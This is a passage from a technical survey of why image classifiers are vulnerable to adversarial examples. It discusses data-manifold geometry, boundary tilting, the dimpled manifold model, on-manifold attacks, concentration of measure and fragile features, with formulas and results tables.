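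With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, fairly common values for image networks, weight decay would reach the level the theorem requires in about 87,000 steps, or a little over 200 passes through CIFAR-10 at 128 images per step. Many image networks are trained with roughly this much weight decay and are still easy to fool, so leftover initial weights are probably not the main reason for their errors.

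The proofs also depend heavily on the data manifold being flat. On a circle, the normal direction at $(1,0)$ is the tangent direction at $(0,1)$, so every weight receives some gradient from the data and none stays frozen. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Real images are not confined to a subspace either. According to their principal component analysis, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, and the remaining 5% is spread over more than 2,800 others. Training therefore moves the weights in those other directions, but only slightly.

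### How much of the tube the training data can cover

A robust classifier has to be right throughout the tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the data. To study when this is possible, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define the decision axis as the set of points that are equally close to two classes and no closer to any other data. For two classes on parallel planes, it is the plane halfway between them. Let $r$ be the shortest distance from the data to this axis. If $\epsilon < r$, a classifier that uses the axis as its boundary makes no errors in the tube, so a robust classifier exists whenever the classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart.

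The best boundary depends on the norm, however. For two concentric spheres in 3,072 dimensions, with radii 1 and 3, the decision axis in the $L_2$ norm is the sphere of radius 2, at a distance of 1 from both classes. In the $L_\infty$ norm, where balls are cubes whose corners lie far from the centre, the axis comes within an $L_2$ distance of about 0.05 of the inner sphere. A classifier with the best $L_\infty$ boundary would therefore be easy to fool with a small $L_2$ perturbation.

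Robust boundaries can also be more complicated than accurate ones. A network built from ReLU units, like the one above, has a boundary made of flat pieces. Three straight segments are enough to separate two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3 in the plane. If the boundary must also stay 0.9 away from both circles, it needs at least eight segments, because each must fit inside a narrower ring. For spheres in $d$ dimensions, the number of pieces needed for near-optimal robustness grows exponentially with $d$. That result is for data that fill all but one of the dimensions, so it does not transfer directly to manifolds of much lower dimension.

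Adversarial training pushes a network to be right in balls around the training points. Those balls may cover very little of the tube. For $n$ samples from a $k$-dimensional manifold $M$ in $d$ dimensions, with balls of the same radius $\epsilon$ as the tube, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that

$$\frac{\text{volume of the balls}}{\text{volume of the tube}} \;\le\; \frac{n\,V_d\,\epsilon^{d}}{V_{d-k}\,\epsilon^{d-k}\,\operatorname{vol}_k(M)},$$

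where $V_j$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $j$ dimensions and $\operatorname{vol}_k(M)$ is the $k$-dimensional volume of the manifold. The result assumes that $\epsilon$ is small enough for the tube not to run into itself. The bound compares $n$ balls that do not overlap with a tube built by placing a $(d-k)$-dimensional ball of radius $\epsilon$ across the manifold at every point.

For a flat square of area 1, $k = 2$. Since $V_d/V_{d-2} = 2\pi/d$, the bound simplifies to $2\pi\epsilon^2 n/d$. With 1,000 samples and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is $62.8/d$. In 3,072 dimensions, the balls cover at most 2.0% of the tube. In 20 dimensions, the bound is 314%, so it does not rule out full coverage.

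The same 1,000 balls cover the square many times over, since each meets it in a disc of area 0.03. But most of the volume of a high-dimensional tube lies near its surface, so a typical point in the tube is nearly 0.1 from the square. To be inside the ball around a sample as well, the point must be within about $0.1\sqrt{2/3072} \approx 0.0026$ of that sample, measured along the square. A thousand discs of that radius have a total area of 0.02, which matches the earlier figure of 2%.

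This result is about volume, and it implies errors only if the classifier behaves arbitrarily outside the balls. It also depends on using the same radius for training and attack. If training makes the classifier correct within 0.2 of each sample, and the other class is far enough away to allow this, 64 samples at the centres of an eight-by-eight grid are enough to protect the whole tube of radius 0.1 in any ambient dimension. Every point of the square is within 0.09 of a sample, so every point of the tube is within 0.19 of one.

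Real networks do make errors between the balls, at least on artificial data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed two flat, two-dimensional squares a distance of 2 apart and adversarially trained networks with an $L_2$ budget of 1, the largest that makes sense. With 450 training points, balls of radius 1 covered both squares completely. Yet an iterative attack starting from test points midway between the samples succeeded with budgets below 1, and the required budget fell as the codimension rose. Training on 1,682 and then 6,498 points helped, especially in low codimension.

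### Why high codimension is not enough

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, was robust at every budget up to 1 on the same squares with only 450 training points. If a point moves a distance $h$ away from a flat square in a normal direction that does not lead toward the other class, its squared distance to every training point grows by the same $h^2$, so the nearest training point stays the nearest. In the example of the line in the plane, a nearest-neighbour classifier with training points at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ has the vertical axis as its boundary, which corresponds to $b=0$.

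For manifolds in general, the guarantee follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose every point of the manifold has a training point of its own class within $\delta$. A point in the tube is then at most $\epsilon+\delta$ from a training point of its own class, and at least $2r-\epsilon$ from every other class. The nearest-neighbour label is therefore correct throughout the tube if $\delta < 2(r-\epsilon)$. A classifier whose labels are guaranteed correct only within $r$ of the training points needs $\delta \le r-\epsilon$, so its training points must be twice as close together.

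A factor of two in spacing becomes an exponential factor in the number of samples. For two parallel flat pieces of dimension $k$, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the ball-based classifier needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many training points as nearest neighbours. That is twice as many for $k=2$ and about a thousand times as many for $k=20$. The gap is a worst case, because it lets the ball-based classifier err anywhere outside its balls, which no actual training procedure sets out to do. The result for nearest neighbours matters more here. The number of training points it requires depends on $k$ and not on $d$, so high codimension alone does not make a classifier fragile. (Later work on adversarial training with Voronoi constraints builds on this observation.)

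The guarantee is of little practical use for images. Putting a training point within 0.5 of every location in a 20-dimensional cube with side 1 takes at least 40 million points, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Results on MNIST are mixed. Nearest neighbours kept 78% accuracy on digits perturbed with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, while an adversarially trained network fell to 0%, but the attack had targeted the network. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then wrote a successful attack for nearest neighbours. Some of the resulting digits had begun to look like the other class, so part of the apparent failure may be because their true class had changed.

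### Tilting toward directions of low variance

Images vary a little in nearly every direction, which a theory of exactly flat data leaves out. Tanay and Griffin (2016) analyse linear classifiers on such data in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They measure tilt as the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. In the example of the line in the plane, $b/a$ is the tangent of this angle, so $b/a=10$ is a tilt of about 84 degrees.

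Suppose the data are Gaussian, with variance 1 in a useful direction and one millionth of that in another. Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees toward the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the labels but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical data point. A direction with small enough variance therefore lets the boundary tilt almost as freely as a direction with no variance would.

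They also give overfitting as a reason why training would use that freedom. In an artificial problem, one class of images had a black right half and the other a white right half, with random noise on the left. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no rule can classify reliably. With regularisation, a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the gap between classes, ignored most of these noise images, and its boundary tilted by about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, it fitted all of them by using accidental differences in low-variance directions, and its boundary tilted by 87 degrees, so that barely visible noise could fool it.

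The same happened with handwritten 3s and 7s. Across seven strengths of regularisation, the tilt rose from about 4 degrees at the strongest to 83 degrees at the weakest, and test error was lowest in between. At the three weakest settings, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the weight vector drew mostly on directions of low variance.

Unlike the mechanism that Melamed and colleagues describe, boundary tilting does not use directions with no variance at all, such as pixels that are black in every image, because they are useless for fitting the data. In the example of the line, a support vector machine would set $b=0$, while gradient descent leaves $b$ at its initial value. An unregularised network could suffer from both problems.

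Regularisation prevented the tilt only when it acted on pixel values. Tanay and Griffin tested a classifier on digits rescaled so that every principal component had variance 1, a common preprocessing step called whitening. After this rescaling, a modest weight on a component whose original variance was tiny amounts to an enormous weight on the pixels. The classifier's test error was 1.5%, but its tilt was indistinguishable from 90 degrees, and perturbations of length around $10^{-18}$ changed its labels. A penalty on the weights of a deep network need not correspond to a penalty in pixel space either, so the success of weight decay in a shallow network may not carry over.

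Tanay and Griffin intended their account to replace the linear explanation from 2014, in which many tiny changes add up across thousands of inputs. They object that the unperturbed image's score also grows with the number of inputs, so the ratio of the change in score to the score itself stays the same. When they enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the perturbations needed to fool the classifier were no less visible. This is a good argument against blaming the number of pixels alone. But enlarging an image adds redundant pixels, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens when the added dimensions carry new, weakly varying detail.

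Tilting is still a hypothesis for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin propose it because the perturbations that fool deep networks look like fine-grained noise, as do those that fool their overfitted linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions, which would explain why the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like recognisable objects.

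### The dimpled manifold

The dimpled manifold model of Shamir and colleagues is a proposed explanation of how a nonlinear boundary reaches such a position during training. In their account, a randomly initialised boundary passes well above the sheet of images in some places and well below it in others, and it mislabels one of the two classes in each of these places. Training first pulls the boundary toward the sheet until it lies close against it, then forms dimples that pass under some clusters of images and over others. This is easier than fitting a wall between clusters scattered over the sheet, because a dimple under one cluster does not interfere with a dimple over another. It is easier still when the score changes steeply in the vertical direction, because very shallow dimples are then enough.

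Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small simulations, using a network with one hidden layer and data on a line in a square or on a plane in a cube. The boundary can't be drawn for CIFAR-10, so they tracked its average distance from the test images while training a deep network. The distance fell during the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model, but they note that the distance was already quite small at initialisation, so clinging explains less of how close the boundary ends up to the images.

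The model consists of three claims: images lie near a low-dimensional manifold, the decision boundary passes very close to that manifold, and the classifier's score changes steeply in a direction roughly perpendicular to it. Shamir and colleagues take the first claim from earlier work. They treat the second as equivalent to the known fact that nearly every image has an adversarial example close by, so it cannot count as separate evidence. They test the third with experiments on real images.

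To represent the manifold, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. They estimated the tangent directions by changing each number slightly and recording how the reconstruction changed. They then split each adversarial perturbation into a part along these directions and a part perpendicular to them, and also ran attacks confined to one or the other.

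| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the autoencoder's manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of perturbation ÷ length of its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Same ratio expected for a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Share of the score change due to the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance needed on the manifold ÷ distance needed without restriction | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |

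The perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the estimated manifold, but so is almost any vector when the manifold has few dimensions. They were less perpendicular than random vectors on MNIST and ImageNet, and slightly more perpendicular only on CIFAR-10.

The last two rows of the table add little further support because they largely follow from the first ratio, $R$. If the score is roughly linear near the image and the attack follows its gradient, the on-manifold part must account for $1/R^2$ of the change in score, which gives 7%, 3% and 3%. An attack restricted to the manifold must also go $R$ times as far as an unrestricted one. The measured values are close to these predictions. The experiments therefore suggest that networks are about as sensitive in an average normal direction as in an average tangent direction, and that there are many more normal directions. This fits the idea that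 training leaves off-manifold directions poorly controlled, but it is not good evidence that networks make special use of them.

The estimated manifold is also far from the images. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88, while an unrestricted attack needed to move an image only about 0.3. (The reported mean squared error of 0.0001 would imply a smaller gap, about 0.55 if it is averaged over pixel values, but even that exceeds the attack distance.) An adversarial example is therefore at most slightly further from the autoencoder's surface than its original. The tangent directions still seem to capture real features of the images, because attacks confined to them made visible, meaningful changes, such as shortening an aeroplane's wings to make it look like a bird.

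Pictures with only one direction perpendicular to the sheet can also mislead. Shamir and colleagues suggest that training on random noise should deepen the dimples much as adversarial training does, since most random noise is perpendicular to the sheet. But Goodfellow's group found that training on noise gave no real protection against FGSM. In three dimensions, a random perturbation has a good chance of pointing largely up or down, but with 3,000 perpendicular directions, its component along the adversarial one is only about a fiftieth of its length.

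Shamir and colleagues also apply the model to a puzzling 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. Ilyas's team perturbed every training image so that a network mistook it for another class, labelled it as that class, and trained a new network on these images alone. The new network still classified ordinary test images well. The team concluded that the perturbations contain real but fragile features of the target class, which people do not notice.

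The dimpled model gives an alternative, geometric explanation. Suppose the original boundary passes one unit below the cats and one unit above the birds. The attack moves cats down two units and birds up two units, so each ends up one unit beyond the boundary. A new network is then trained on the raised birds, labelled "cat", and the lowered cats, labelled "not cat". Its boundary has to pass below the raised birds and above the lowered cats. If its dimples are also one unit deep, the boundary lands where the old one was, and the network labels the original cats correctly. Shamir and colleagues consider this compatible with the feature-based explanation.

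Neither explanation covers every adversarial example. Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others. In a repeat of the mislabelling experiment with these perturbations, the new network failed to learn the original classes. The result came two years before the dimpled model, but it is hard to reconcile with any version in which all networks share the same "up" and "down". Networks trained on the same images may instead have steep scores in different normal directions. Shamir and colleagues list transfer between networks as the main problem their model leaves open. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still describes the cause of adversarial examples as unsettled, with linearity, tilting, dimples and fragile features among the candidates.

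## Do adversarial examples leave the manifold?

The dimpled manifold model and the proofs about flat data both place a classifier's errors off the data manifold. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) surveyed the field in *Adversarial Examples* and judged that nobody had produced enough evidence for this. Measurements on simple images do show that ordinary attacks leave the manifold. But almost any small change to an image also leaves it, and attackers can find errors on the manifold too.

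### When a 5 becomes a 6

An attacker who stays on the manifold can still change what a picture shows. Take a handwritten 5 and gradually close the gap at its lower left. Every picture along the way is plausible handwriting, but at some point the digit becomes a 6, and a classifier that then answers "6" is right. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, exclude such cases by definition. For an image $x$ of class $y$, a changed image $\tilde x$ on the manifold is an on-manifold adversarial example if

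$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x)\ \text{ for all } y' \neq y,$$

where $p(y \mid \tilde x)$ is the probability of class $y$ given the image, under the distribution that produces the data. If 60% of the people who draw a certain shape mean a 5, answering "6" is an error. If only 40% do and the rest mean a 6, it is not.

The condition also matters for a well-known argument that accuracy and robustness conflict. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on a certain artificial dataset. Stutz and colleagues object that the attacker in that proof may change the true class, so some of the answers counted as errors are correct.

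Nobody knows $p$ for real images, so Stutz and colleagues approximate the manifold of each class with a VAE-GAN. This is an autoencoder trained alongside a second network that tries to tell its outputs from real images. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers $z$, its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. The attack changes the code instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\operatorname{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big).$$

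They treat everything the decoder for 5s generates as a 5, because that decoder was trained only on 5s. Being generated by it is a slightly weaker condition than their definition requires. If a shape is three times as common among 6s as among 5s, and both digits are equally frequent, it is a 6 with probability 75%, yet a good decoder for 5s can still generate it. Some of the errors they count may therefore be correct classifications.

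### Where ordinary attacks end up

Stutz and colleagues built a dataset called FONTS to measure distance from a manifold without approximating the manifold. It contains 28-by-28-pixel pictures of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Six numbers determine each picture once the letter and typeface are fixed. The researchers attacked classifiers with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 of its range, and then searched for the picture in the same letter and typeface that was closest to each adversarial example. The closest picture was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the size of the perturbation.

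They repeated the measurement on EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters, approximating the manifold near each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. The perturbations again appeared almost perpendicular to the manifold.

As in Shamir and colleagues' experiments, a random perturbation would have given nearly the same result. With six tangent directions out of 784, the part of a random vector perpendicular to the manifold has about 99.6% of the vector's length, and with 50 it has about 97%. The measurements therefore show that the perturbed images lie off the manifold, but not that attacks favour directions off it. For handwriting, no classifier is needed to show that perturbed images leave the manifold, because some background pixels are black in every image and any change to them produces a picture that cannot occur in the data.

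### Errors on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also found on-manifold errors on FONTS, EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CelebA (photographs of faces, which the network labelled male or female). These errors were considerably harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and the changes to the images were meaningful. For example, one attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. On CelebA most of the results looked unrealistic, because the VAE-GANs modelled faces poorly.

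To see how these errors relate to ordinary mistakes, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew and test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST. They argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors found by deliberate search, since such examples lie where real data can occur.

By contrast, the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed as test error fell, except for adversarially trained networks. This is only limited evidence, because a budget of 0.3 is enough to fool an undefended network on most images of this kind, and a rate already close to 100% can change little. On CelebA, however, they also measured the average perturbation size and reached the same conclusion. More data of the same kind made the networks more accurate without making them much more or less robust.

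These results suggest a training method. On-manifold adversarial training uses the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training, but the inner attack changes latent codes:

$$\min_w \sum_{n} \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\operatorname{dec}(z_n+\zeta);\,w),\, y_n\big),$$

where $w$ stands for the network's weights and $z_n$ is the code of training image $n$. With the true manifold of FONTS, this reduced test error substantially, especially when there were few training images. A learned VAE-GAN worked nearly as well there. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the manifold is harder to learn. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Stutz and colleagues recovered the gain without a generative model, by searching for the shift, shear, scaling and rotation of each image that most confused the network. This worked better than applying such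 transformations at random.

On-manifold training did not protect against ordinary attacks. Like tangent noise in the flat example, it moves training points only along the manifold, so the score can still change steeply in directions that leave it. When Stutz and colleagues combined on-manifold training with ordinary adversarial training, they gained accuracy but lost robustness. On FONTS, ordinary adversarial training alone needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training. They attribute this to the network having to learn noise patterns off the manifold as well as letters.

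### Two concentric spheres

On-manifold adversarial examples can be common near the data even when a network has almost no test error, and even if such examples are themselves test errors. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) constructed such a case in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

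They then ran PGD from points on the inner sphere, rescaling the point to length 1 after every step to keep it on the sphere. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. The other class is 0.3 away, and among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples are on the manifold by construction, and their true class is certain.

A simpler network shows how such errors can be so rare. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

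$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. If one of them is 1.2, the inner sphere pokes through the boundary along that axis. But at a random point each $z_i^2$ is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the $\alpha_i$, and errors in individual coefficients cancel. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside the permitted range, although the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. With unlimited data, the same network learned a perfect boundary.

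Training could even destroy a perfect boundary. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network with all coefficients in the right range, its average loss continued to fall, but errors appeared within 1,000 steps. Cross-entropy loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, so training can reduce the average loss while making the network less accurate on rare points.

They also proved a limit that applies to every classifier on this dataset. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong. The average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

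$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. The proof starts from a known geometric result: of all error regions of a given size, a round cap at one pole is the farthest from the rest of the sphere on average. A single coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the cap begins at the height given by the formula.

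In three dimensions, a cap containing 1% of the sphere extends only 11 degrees from its pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap containing 1% begins at a height of 0.10, about 6 degrees from the equator, and nearly all of the sphere is close to the equator. Doubling the distance to 0.21 requires reducing the error rate from 1% to about two in a million. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of most of the probability in many high-dimensional spaces to lie close to any set that is not extremely small.

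Trained networks came close to this limit across three architectures and five training-set sizes. On this dataset, they are therefore about as vulnerable as their test error implies, and a regulariser could greatly increase the distance to the nearest error only if it also reduced the test error.

### Do images behave like the spheres?

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the spheres were under-sampled. They were, since covering a 499-dimensional sphere with balls of radius 0.18 would take more than $10^{300}$ points. But no training set could be that large, so the more useful objection is that images probably have a far lower intrinsic dimension. The attack by Gilmer and colleagues found no errors in networks trained on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions. For a sphere with an intrinsic dimension of 25, near the upper end of common estimates for CIFAR-10, the limit at 1% error is about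 0.45 instead of 0.10. The spheres would be more relevant if images had an intrinsic dimension in the hundreds, which those estimates cannot rule out.

Images also vary far more in some directions than in others, unlike points on a sphere. To test how this affects the limit, Gilmer and colleagues cut off 1% of MNIST images along one of the directions of greatest variance. The average distance from an image to that region was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network that misclassified 0.7% of the digits had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the data therefore allows errors to be about five times farther away at a similar error rate, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that robustness on MNIST could improve a good deal before test error has to fall. A region cut off along a direction of low variance contained only 0.01% of the images but was 0.084 away on average, as the boundary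 tilting account would predict for a tilted classifier.

Other theorems apply concentration of measure to the whole space of images. One of them, by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, assumes that each class is spread over the cube of possible images with a density of at most $U$. If the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, the chance that an image of that class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an $L_2$ distance of $\epsilon$, is at least

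$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

With $U=1$, a budget of $\epsilon = 1$ is enough to make this 99%. For a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, that budget corresponds to a typical change of 2.3 levels out of 255 per colour value.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption about density in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They reduced large images of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to several sizes, and enclosed each class in a box aligned with its principal components. For seeds at 64 by 64 pixels, the sides of the average class's box had a geometric mean of about 0.16, where 1 is the full range of a pixel value. The box's volume is that mean raised to the power of 12,288, which is extremely small, so $U$ is extremely large. The theorem then guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ reaches about 84, while opposite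 corners of the cube are only 111 apart. The boxes came from augmented copies of a few hundred images per class, so the true classes are probably larger, but not by nearly enough to make the bound useful.

This finding agrees with the manifold hypothesis, which also implies that images occupy a negligible volume. It does not refute the theorem about spheres, because that theorem concerns how probability is spread over a sphere, which itself has no volume.

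Yet the attacks became easier at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network on the food images, the typical change fell from 4.5 levels out of 255 at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.9 levels at 400 by 400. This is about a sixfold fall in mean squared change, and the fall for the AI-generated images was more than twentyfold. Tanay and Griffin had seen no such effect when they enlarged images of handwritten digits, but the enlargement added no detail.

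"Easier" here means that the perturbation is less visible per pixel. Its total length on the food images rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. These figures would not fit an account in which the boundary moves closer to the data in absolute distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the data or from the networks' architecture.

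### Attacks along an approximate manifold

For photographs, every on-manifold attack depends on a substitute for the manifold. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, compared two. Their generative attack changes the latent code of a generative model, much as Stutz and colleagues' attack does. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

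| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD on pixels | Accuracy under PGD on latent codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Adversarial, on pixels | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Adversarial, on latent codes | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| Both kinds of adversarial training | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

On both MNIST and ImageNet, each kind of adversarial training protected mainly against the attack used in training. Adversarial training on pixels left the network almost defenceless against changes to the latent code.

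Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. This is true for the adversarially trained networks, but the results for ordinary networks are mixed. There, PGD on pixels was slightly stronger than the on-manifold attack on ImageNet and clearly stronger on MNIST, where it left 3.9% accuracy compared with 10.7%. The two attack budgets are also not comparable, because one limits the change to each pixel and the other limits the change to each latent number, which may alter the image a great deal.

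Training on the generated CIFAR-10 images lowered clean accuracy by 13 percentage points, which suggests that the images were not very realistic. Realistic images should have raised accuracy, as they did for Stutz and colleagues on simple images. On ImageNet, the same method raised clean accuracy from 74.7% to 78.1%, so the generated images there may have matched the data more closely.

The eigenspace attack confines a perturbation to the principal components along which a class varies most, or to those along which it varies least, with the same $L_2$ budget in both cases. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell to 12% under attacks along the top 500 directions, 22% under attacks along the bottom 500, and about 5% under an unrestricted attack. With equal budgets and equal numbers of directions, the network was therefore more sensitive where the data vary most. This counts against the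 idea that training controls a network well along the data and badly elsewhere. An unrestricted attacker still gains from the directions where the data vary less because there are so many of them.

However, principal components approximate a curved manifold poorly, as in the example of the moving white dot. A step within the top 500 components can produce a picture that is not a possible photograph. The experiment most directly compares broad patterns with fine ones.

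The corresponding figures for an adversarially trained network are hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% for attacks along 1,000 directions. They assign the lower figure to the directions of least variance, yet conclude that the directions of greatest variance are more dangerous. Both figures are also below the 73.22% they report under an unrestricted attack, which should reduce accuracy at least as much if the budget is the same.

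Their theory gives a reason why adversarial training might neglect the manifold. In a model with Gaussian data, they calculate that adversarial training in all directions fits a distribution in which a variance of $\lambda$ has grown by the factor

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{L\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac14 + \frac{1}{L\lambda}},$$

where $L$ is a penalty on the size of the perturbation. If $L\lambda = 100$, the factor is 1.02, and if $L\lambda = 0.1$, it is 13.7. Adversarial training thus changes what the model learns mostly in directions where the data hardly vary.

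### Classes that overlap along the manifold

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, propose that classifiers become vulnerable to adversarial examples when the main directions of variation are not enough to separate the classes. They call high-variance features "on-manifold" and low-variance features "off-manifold", so their manifold has some thickness. In their example of classifying birds and insects, wing length varies a lot and usually distinguishes the two, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies little within either class but separates them completely.

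The most robust boundary relies on the beak wherever wing lengths overlap, but gradient descent is slow to find it. The loss curves most sharply in high-variance directions, which limits the step size in every direction. Let $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$ be the standard deviations of the high-variance and low-variance features. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, Haldar and colleagues calculate that the number of steps needed to learn the weights on the low-variance features grows like $(\sigma_\parallel/\sigma_\perp)^2$. If $\sigma_\perp$ is a hundredth of $\sigma_\parallel$, this factor is 10,000. Before then, the boundary can slant between the classes, with every training example on the correct side but many close to the boundary.

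This is nearly the opposite of Tanay and Griffin's account, in which a classifier trained for too long fits noise and so relies too much on low-variance directions. Both accounts could be true of different directions. As a remedy, Tanay and Griffin would regularise, whereas Haldar and colleagues recommend longer training or second-order methods, which adjust the step size to the curvature in each direction.

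They report high robust accuracy from ordinary training alone. A network trained with a second-order method reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with a budget of 0.3. Another, trained with a first-order method for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, reached about 60% at 8/255, well above the 44% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network retained under AutoAttack.

Gradient masking probably explains at least part of this. The training loss was almost zero after about ten passes, and further training tends to keep increasing the scores, which can cause the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein demonstrated. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, did not become more robust with longer training. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a different kind of margin, but distinguishing between the explanations would require an attack that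 does not depend on the scale of the scores.

### Fragile features that really predict the class

Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelling experiment led them to a different explanation, that small perturbations work because the network has learned patterns that do predict the class but that a small change can reverse.

In one Gaussian model of the kind they analysed, each input has two independent features. The first averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two features are equally informative, and the most accurate classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. Its accuracy is 92%, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses only the first feature. But the distance from the average member of a class to its boundary is 0.2, compared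 with 1 for the single-feature classifier, and the shortest path runs almost entirely along the second feature.

Under Stutz and colleagues' definition, this fragile classifier has no on-manifold adversarial examples, because it always chooses the most probable class. Someone who could see only the first feature would disagree and say that a tiny, invisible change had fooled the classifier. The two views differ partly over whether the data distribution or human perception determines the true class.

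An adversarial example can leave the manifold and still contain a feature that genuinely predicts a class. Such a feature has to vary across the data, so it cannot lie entirely in directions where the data never vary, but it can lie in directions where they vary slightly. A perturbed image may also combine features that are each common in the data but never occur together. For example, a photograph with the shape of a cat and the fine texture of a dog may be off the manifold for this reason, even though the texture is a genuine feature of dogs.

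The conflict is with the narrower claim that off-manifold sensitivity is an arbitrary leftover of training. In Melamed and colleagues' setting, the fragile directions come from random initial weights and contain no information about the classes, so a second network could not learn to recognise ordinary images from them. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer between networks and behave more like such leftovers, so real networks may well have both kinds of weakness. Regularisation that removes a leftover sensitivity does not reduce accuracy on the data, whereas removing the fragile feature in the Gaussian example lowers accuracy from 92% to 84%.

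## Penalising change along or around the manifold

A penalty can reduce a classifier's sensitivity only in the directions in which it penalises change. Most early methods that used the shape of the data penalised change along the manifold, because their designers wanted accurate classifiers from few labels. Removing off-manifold errors requires a penalty on change in the directions normal to the manifold.

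### Two parts of the gradient

At a point on the manifold, Pythagoras' theorem splits the squared gradient of a score $f$ into a tangent part and a normal part:

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = \|\nabla_T f\|^2 + \|\nabla_N f\|^2 .$$

For the line in the plane, where $f(t,s) = t + cs$, the two parts are 1 and $c^2$. If $f$ is nearly linear around an image $x$, the distance to the decision boundary is about $f(x)/\|\nabla f\|$, so the boundary is close to $x$ when either part is large.

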